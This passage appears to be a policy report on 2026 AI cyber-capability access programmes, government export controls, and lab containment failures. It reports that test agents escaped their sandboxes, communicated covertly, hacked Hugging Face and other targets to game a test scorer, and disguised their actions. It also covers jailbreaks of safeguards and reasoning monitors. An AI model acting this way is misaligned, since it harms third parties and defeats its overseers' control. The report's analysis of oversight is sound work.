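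Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Mythos was a general-purpose model, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, so everyone else also could not use it for work unrelated to hacking.

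OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. In April it added more tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained for security work. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, OpenAI restricted that model to verified defenders on 30 April, after earlier criticising Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos.

### The executive order of 2 June

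On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Many supplied power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

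Hours later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had invited AI executives to a ceremony in late May to sign a nearly identical draft, but the White House abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. These agencies would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Officials had until 1 August to design a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing such models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The government could have a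 covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Developers did not have to take part. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval for an AI model. Because the tests are classified, outsiders have little chance of judging whether the threshold is set correctly.

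### A restriction that users could not see

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went to the public.

Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocked a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A programmer asking for help with an ordinary security problem might therefore get an answer from the weaker model.

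Fable normally notified users when this happened. However, the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reports in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that Anthropic did not notify users whose requests it suspected were for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. AI researchers accused the company of misleading its users and holding back open research. On 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

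One argument for restricting distillation is safety, because somebody could use it to copy a model's skills without its safeguards. But the restriction also protected Anthropic from competitors, and users could not tell which purpose it served. Hiding the restriction made matters worse, because users could not contest a block they didn't know about, and a researcher might publish results about Fable that actually came from Opus.

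### Nearly three weeks under export controls

The government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

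The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known time the United States has used export controls in this way. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any power to license AI models. The Commerce Department's older powers over exports were still enough to take one off the market.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. The shutdown also cut off people using the models for defence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's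 AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security and technology industries.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the jailbroken Fable had done. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. The company had an obvious interest in this result. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

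Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the classifier also raised more false alarms during routine programming.

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (around 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Fable returned to users around the world. Anthropic was still talking with officials about when its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos again.

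Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It also proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four points:

- how much they add to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack they help with
- how easily someone could turn them into a real attack
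- how easily others could find them.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first point. With an agreed scale, the government could still have acted in June, but its decision would have been easier to defend or criticise.

### Whether the controls were a punishment

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk", according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Analysts at the Stimson Center therefore worried that officials could use safety powers to discipline a company they considered disobedient. They thought the breadth of the export ban strengthened this suspicion.

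Some of the evidence supports them. Officials restricted Anthropic's models but not rival models that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same things. The government gave no detailed written reasons when it imposed the controls. Banning all foreign users was also a severe response to a jailbreak that a new classifier could block.

Other evidence favours the official explanation. The warning came from Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor with no obvious reason to take the Pentagon's side. Mythos was an exceptionally capable hacking tool, so officials had grounds to worry about any weakness in Fable's safeguards. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. The government may have turned to compulsion only because its request had failed, or it may have been punishing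 Anthropic for refusing.

The public record does not establish the motive, but it does show how much pressure the government could apply. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not like the risk that officials might switch off its main product at any time. Cooperation with government testing was still voluntary under the order of 2 June, but a company in that position would find it hard to refuse.

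### How an applicant gets in

After the shutdown, both companies turned their improvised lists of partners into permanent programmes. OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers in August. Anthropic introduced three tiers on 6 October, and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and a similar guide by OpenAI describe these tiers:

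| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | organisations and individuals | responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users each | authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users each | authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
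| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | organisations and individuals | reviewing code, analysing malicious software, checking repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | organisations | advanced security tests and research into new flaws |

To join Anthropic's programme, an individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, holds the images. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. For the two higher tiers, it must also provide evidence of expertise, such as professional certificates or a test report with confidential parts blacked out. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one. It sets no target for the highest tier, where it reviews each applicant with the US government.

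Organisations in the higher tiers must also have background checks for their staff, secure logins and company-controlled devices. Anthropic asks them to attest to these measures. For work with dangerous pathogens, by contrast, the FBI checks each person's records.

Approval covers particular accounts and purposes. Anthropic told a software company in a September email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it had adjusted the safeguards to allow the uses the applicant had described. An administrator usually has to switch on the extra functions for chosen staff. Every tier still forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

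OpenAI's test of its models on advanced hacking requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws together, shows how much the tier matters. Some of a model's safeguards are separate systems that screen requests, while others come from training the model to refuse. Daybreak Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, but left its training unchanged. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the hacking requests for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red users that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95 per cent.

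OpenAI announced these tiers days after it delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the hacking abilities the model had shown in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It began releasing Astra in September, and the public can now use it with standard safeguards. Blue approval relaxes these safeguards only if the user's organisation also has Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval for any relaxation. GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

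Both companies monitor what approved users do. Anthropic normally keeps their requests and the answers for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. It exempts some organisations from this storage, which makes any misuse harder to investigate. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. OpenAI tells approved users to contact its support staff if a safeguard wrongly blocks their work. Neither company's guide mentions an appeal to anyone outside the company. An American soldier who loses certification for nuclear duty has more protection than a security researcher whose living depends on one of these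 models, because the soldier is entitled to written reasons and a review by a more senior officer.

### Who stayed outside

For two months after April, organisations lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Axios argued that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their models' frightening abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals. Selective access also gave the two companies influence over which security firms would succeed, because a firm with the best model may find flaws that its rivals miss.

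Foreign governments and companies were in the weakest position. Some had joined Glasswing by June, but a US government order cut them off, and American organisations got Mythos back first. The government still helps decide who enters Anthropic's highest tier. The Stimson Center warned that countries that fear another cut-off may turn to Chinese models.

Small firms can apply to both companies, but established firms can more easily produce the evidence required. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must show Anthropic that it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. A new company cannot meet those conditions, however skilled its founders are. Firms cannot yet apply if they want to sell a product that lets customers give Mythos their own instructions.

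Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier at either company, apart from a few exceptions at OpenAI. In August OpenAI said approved individuals could have both Blue and Red, but by the end of November individuals could no longer apply for Red. A researcher with a long record of finding dangerous flaws may therefore have access to fewer functions than a beginner at an approved firm. Approval for everyday defensive work can be quick. The researcher who wrote for AppSec Santa ran into a block one morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon.

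Since August, Anthropic has also let customers on its business plans have Mythos scan their code and suggest repairs. They receive the findings but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who only receives a repair cannot steer the model towards an attack. Partners can build similar tools for their own customers. OpenAI similarly lets approved security firms use its restricted models on behalf of customers without giving those customers access.

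### Flaws repaired and access leaked

By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. That is strong evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but weaker evidence that software became much safer, because somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and persuade users to install it. Anthropic acknowledged that these steps had become the bottleneck. Three security organisations said in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers used AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

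The largest published count of repairs involves a publicly available model, Opus 4.8. CyberScoop reports that customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning tool that ran on that model at the time. Much of the repair work evidently did not require a restricted model, though Mythos could find flaws that weaker models missed.

OpenAI's results show the same gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Attackers could have combined them to take over part of the browser's memory, but Google fixed the problem. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and in August OpenAI was still working with others to report and repair them.

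There is much less public evidence about leakage. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton compares the vetting to the identity checks that banks must make on customers. He writes that Mythos is available only to selected companies, "except for when it's not", but gives no details. The AI companies' guides to their programmes contain no figures on how many approved users have misused their access or lost it, so outsiders cannot calculate how often either happens.

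Even careful vetting would leave some risk. If the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations each filled all 25 places in Anthropic's highest tier, about 5,000 people would have access. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 39 per cent (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Unlike a laboratory that has lost a few bacteria, however, an AI company can review a suspect's past requests and close the account to prevent further misuse.

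Anthropic's limits on who can use Mythos also matter less once other developers have similar models. In June Anthropic predicted that many companies would reach the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release their models without safeguards against misuse. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the version it was offering in November, lists a score of 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test of hacking skills, and 61.7 per cent for the previous Mythos. The two companies' models worked on different tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable. OpenAI also vets the users of GPT-6 Cyber, but Anthropic cannot control whether the next developer to build such a model will do the same.

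## AI companies' record as custodians

Tiers and identity checks limit what customers can do with an AI model, but not what the company that built it can do. Its staff may run a model for months before anyone outside can use it, often with its safeguards switched off. In 2026 several companies lost control of models they were testing, and these incidents are the best public evidence of how competent the companies are. There is less evidence about their intent, security and durability.

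### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools while nobody directed each step. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

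According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some tasks in the agents' test were unintentionally impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They gained nothing by it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), because the company's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get round.

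The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also took over part of OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, announcing on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it but that it did not know whose. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity in their own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source on 21 July, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes.

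OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down part of OpenAI's systems. Security staff repaired it, and testing resumed because the managers in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

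OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Not running it resembles the missing filter at Sverdlovsk more than an unforeseeable accident. The escape was harder to predict, because the agents combined several software flaws that OpenAI had not known about.

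OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such rules should help, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside a test environment.

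### What METR was allowed to investigate

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. The three spent six days at its offices over three visits and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the scope of the study. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what was outside that scope, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and how well OpenAI had carried out its own investigation and repairs.

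OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the records they found an agent disguising what it was doing, though only in small trials.

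METR also admits that its staff knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. IAEA inspectors have less reason to worry about losing access, because states under safeguards are legally bound to admit them.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records and interview staff.

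### Other incidents, mostly found late

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It discovered the break-ins only when it checked its logs after OpenAI's announcement, according to Daalder's *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly and that the cases went back to April. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company, according to a news brief carried by SHOOTonline.

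Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, saw similar behaviour in its own tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions, and that one tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later the company published new rules for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that omitted this one. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public, and OpenAI apologised.

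OpenAI also failed to notice that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found those cases. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also used a little-visited German wiki for about two months.

| Target | When | When the company knew | Who told the public |
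|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Australian Medicare (OpenAI) | June | August | Australia's prime minister, September |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | mid-2026 | after Transluce found it | OpenAI confirmed it in September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |

In all four cases, the company did not stop the agents as they broke in. It learned of the problem days or months later, sometimes from outsiders, so there may be other cases that nobody has found.

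The number of incidents is uncertain. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that when California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the state said the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That count may include trivial misbehaviour as well as real break-ins, and we can't calculate a rate from it without the number of test runs.

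Some later incidents did no harm. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. Safety researchers recommend reporting such cases, so a rise in the number of reported incidents does not always mean that companies have become less competent.

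### Models run without their safeguards

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned at a briefing on 29 September that AI companies often run their strongest models internally without important safeguards. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan added that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they actually use the models. He and Manning had just published a paper with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

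OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged the gap Chan warned about, though he did not tie his warning to a specific case. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its models had been running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

A company has a good reason to switch off some safeguards when it tests a model. If the model refuses to hack, a test of its hacking ability measures its refusals and provides little evidence of what a thief could do with the weights. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a company can monitor a model without restricting what it does.

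OpenAI later ran the hacking test with the set-up that ChatGPT's users get and found that attempts to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the missing protections had made a large difference. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out and a company ran 20,000 of them, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to one in a million, the chance of at least one escape would fall to about 2 per cent. This calculation assumes that agents act independently, which the ones in July did not.

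### Whether the companies have been candid

None of these incidents shows that a company wanted its models to attack anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The more serious doubts about intent are whether companies put their release schedules ahead of other people's safety and whether they tell the truth when something goes wrong.

Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned managers months before the attack that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. After the attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

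California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, though no court has tested the allegations. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed report, brought in independent investigators and notified the organisations affected. It says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

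An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the attack. The company named itself two days later, and it published embarrassing details that it could have kept secret. But OpenAI handled the Medicare case much worse, making Australia wait for information about its own health system until the company chose to send it.

### Protecting the weights

A company can repair its systems after an agent escapes, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. No leading American developer appears to have confirmed the theft of weights it was trying to keep from all outsiders. This is weak evidence of good security, because a company may not notice a theft that leaves the original in place, and it may prefer to keep quiet about one it does notice. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum, and the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it the following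 year.

AI companies have also had lesser failures. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms. In April Bloomberg reported that a few people had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor's systems, though nothing suggests that they copied its weights.

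The companies publish only an outline of their defences. When Anthropic tightened its security in 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls and that two people had to approve access to the model weights, much like the military's two-person rule. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. Copying out two terabytes of weights at one megabyte a second, for example, would take about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop the most capable states. In a 2024 study, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, concluded that no company could yet protect its weights against such an attacker.

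The July incident is also evidence about security. OpenAI's summary of it mentions no copying of weights, but agents gained administrator access to a research system and kept it until the company noticed. A skilled intruder with an equally capable model might have done the same. OpenAI has since further restricted access to its model weights and isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible.

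### A dropped pledge and several pauses

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. The promise was central to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

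Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. The new policy instead commits the company to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

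This reasoning may be correct, but it makes each company's restraint depend on its rivals. A promise to pause is most useful when competition is fierce, but the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause under those conditions. The change took less than three years, under the same leaders.

Both companies nevertheless paused some work within months:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
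- Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted hacking tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training for several weeks.
- OpenAI paused most training and testing of its most capable models in late September. Five days earlier an agent in training had got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users authorised. By early December the company was offering a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

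These decisions cost money, and no law required them, so they count in the companies' favour. OpenAI said the first pause had significantly delayed its research. But the pauses followed public embarrassment, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI's second pause began only four weeks after it had restarted its largest run, which suggests that it was too optimistic in August.

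### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff. They could study a model during training and internal use, when the summer's incidents happened, instead of waiting for the finished product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day.

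OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests have missed, and plans to check whether the company's monitoring can recognise it.
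- Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results when it decides on a release.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team can see only the models and periods agreed with OpenAI, which may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering. Apollo may publish its own conclusions and explain the limits of its access, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

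Altman had promised "employee-like access", but many safety researchers think the programme falls far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

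In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but says the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. If an assessor finds something alarming, the public may hear of it, but OpenAI still decides whether to train or release the model.

Publicity can have some effect. In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that the assessment prompted concern in the field and some calls for new regulation.

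### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Görgen reports that the accord encourages companies to control their models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended break-ins and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said would be each company's board of directors. No public authority receives the report. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the accord but did not say what they would be.

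A board can dismiss a careless chief executive, so an honest audit might still do some good. But directors have a duty to the company and may not want to reveal a fault that would lower its value. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory are also planning a standards body of their own to define how companies should report incidents.

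An Illinois law will require large AI developers to undergo audits starting in 2028. The state can enforce this law in court, unlike the accord, but the first audits will come about two years after the Hugging Face attack. By then the models will be very different from the ones legislators had in mind.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of inspection. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, and its AI Office or independent experts can examine a model directly. The Commission sees the results and must protect trade secrets. It can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and it can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

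The European rules mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe, so the Commission has less power over a research model used only inside an American company, such as the OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

American states have had to rely mostly on older laws. Fifteen of them jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California's lawsuit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It seeks financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If California wins, a judge could impose safeguards that the accord only recommends, but they would apply just to OpenAI and come after the harm.

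## How far the comparison with AI holds

Methods that keep plutonium or smallpox safe will carry over to AI only if the technologies are alike in the ways those methods rely on. Six points matter most to a custodian:

| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | nine states | governments, universities, hospitals and companies | mainly companies; anyone, if the weights are public |
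| Counting | exact for warheads, rough for loose material | possible for vials, not for organisms | possible for chips, not for copies of the weights |
| Copying | each weapon needs more scarce material | easy for someone with a sample and some skill | as easy as copying any large file |
| Separating harmful uses | partly possible | very difficult | very difficult |
| Defence | little against a large attack | often possible, but slow | good against some hacking, uncertain otherwise |
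| Reversing a release | possible for a lost warhead, impossible after an explosion | possible if doctors catch an outbreak early | easy for a model on the developer's computers, impossible for public weights |

Governments have always controlled nuclear weapons, whereas AI comes mainly from private companies. Klyman and Piliero report in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Both public and private organizations hold pathogens.

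In one way a company is easier to supervise than a nuclear state, because it has a government above it. In June 2026 American officials took Fable off the market with a single letter, which nobody could do to a nuclear state's weapons. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than building international frameworks.

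The three technologies differ most in how easily they can be copied. A state that has built one bomb needs several more kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium to build another. A microbiologist can grow more of a stolen pathogen, and anyone with a model's weights can duplicate them perfectly, so in this respect AI is much closer to pathogens than to nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero add that a little extra training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

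Ideas about bombs were always easy to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies stole secrets from the wartime bomb project. Ord concluded that key ideas in AI would leak about as fast even under equally strict security. But the spies could not bring Moscow the plutonium, which Soviet engineers still had to produce, whereas a spy who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product.

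Copying a model's file leaves nothing missing, so material accounting cannot detect the theft. Chips are easier to count, and training the strongest models takes many of them, in buildings that are hard to hide. Running a finished model takes far fewer. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, and one copy runs on 16. A thief could keep the 16 chips needed in a small room. Controls on chips can therefore do much more to stop a newcomer from training a model than to stop a thief from running a stolen one.

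Chips are also harder to track than uranium, partly because they aren't radioactive. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China. One Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, but Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary. Better algorithms may also let developers use fewer chips. Mauricio Baker, one of the scholars Hatz reviews, is more hopeful. He thinks that if governments developed the methods in advance, inspectors who focused on hardware could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed.

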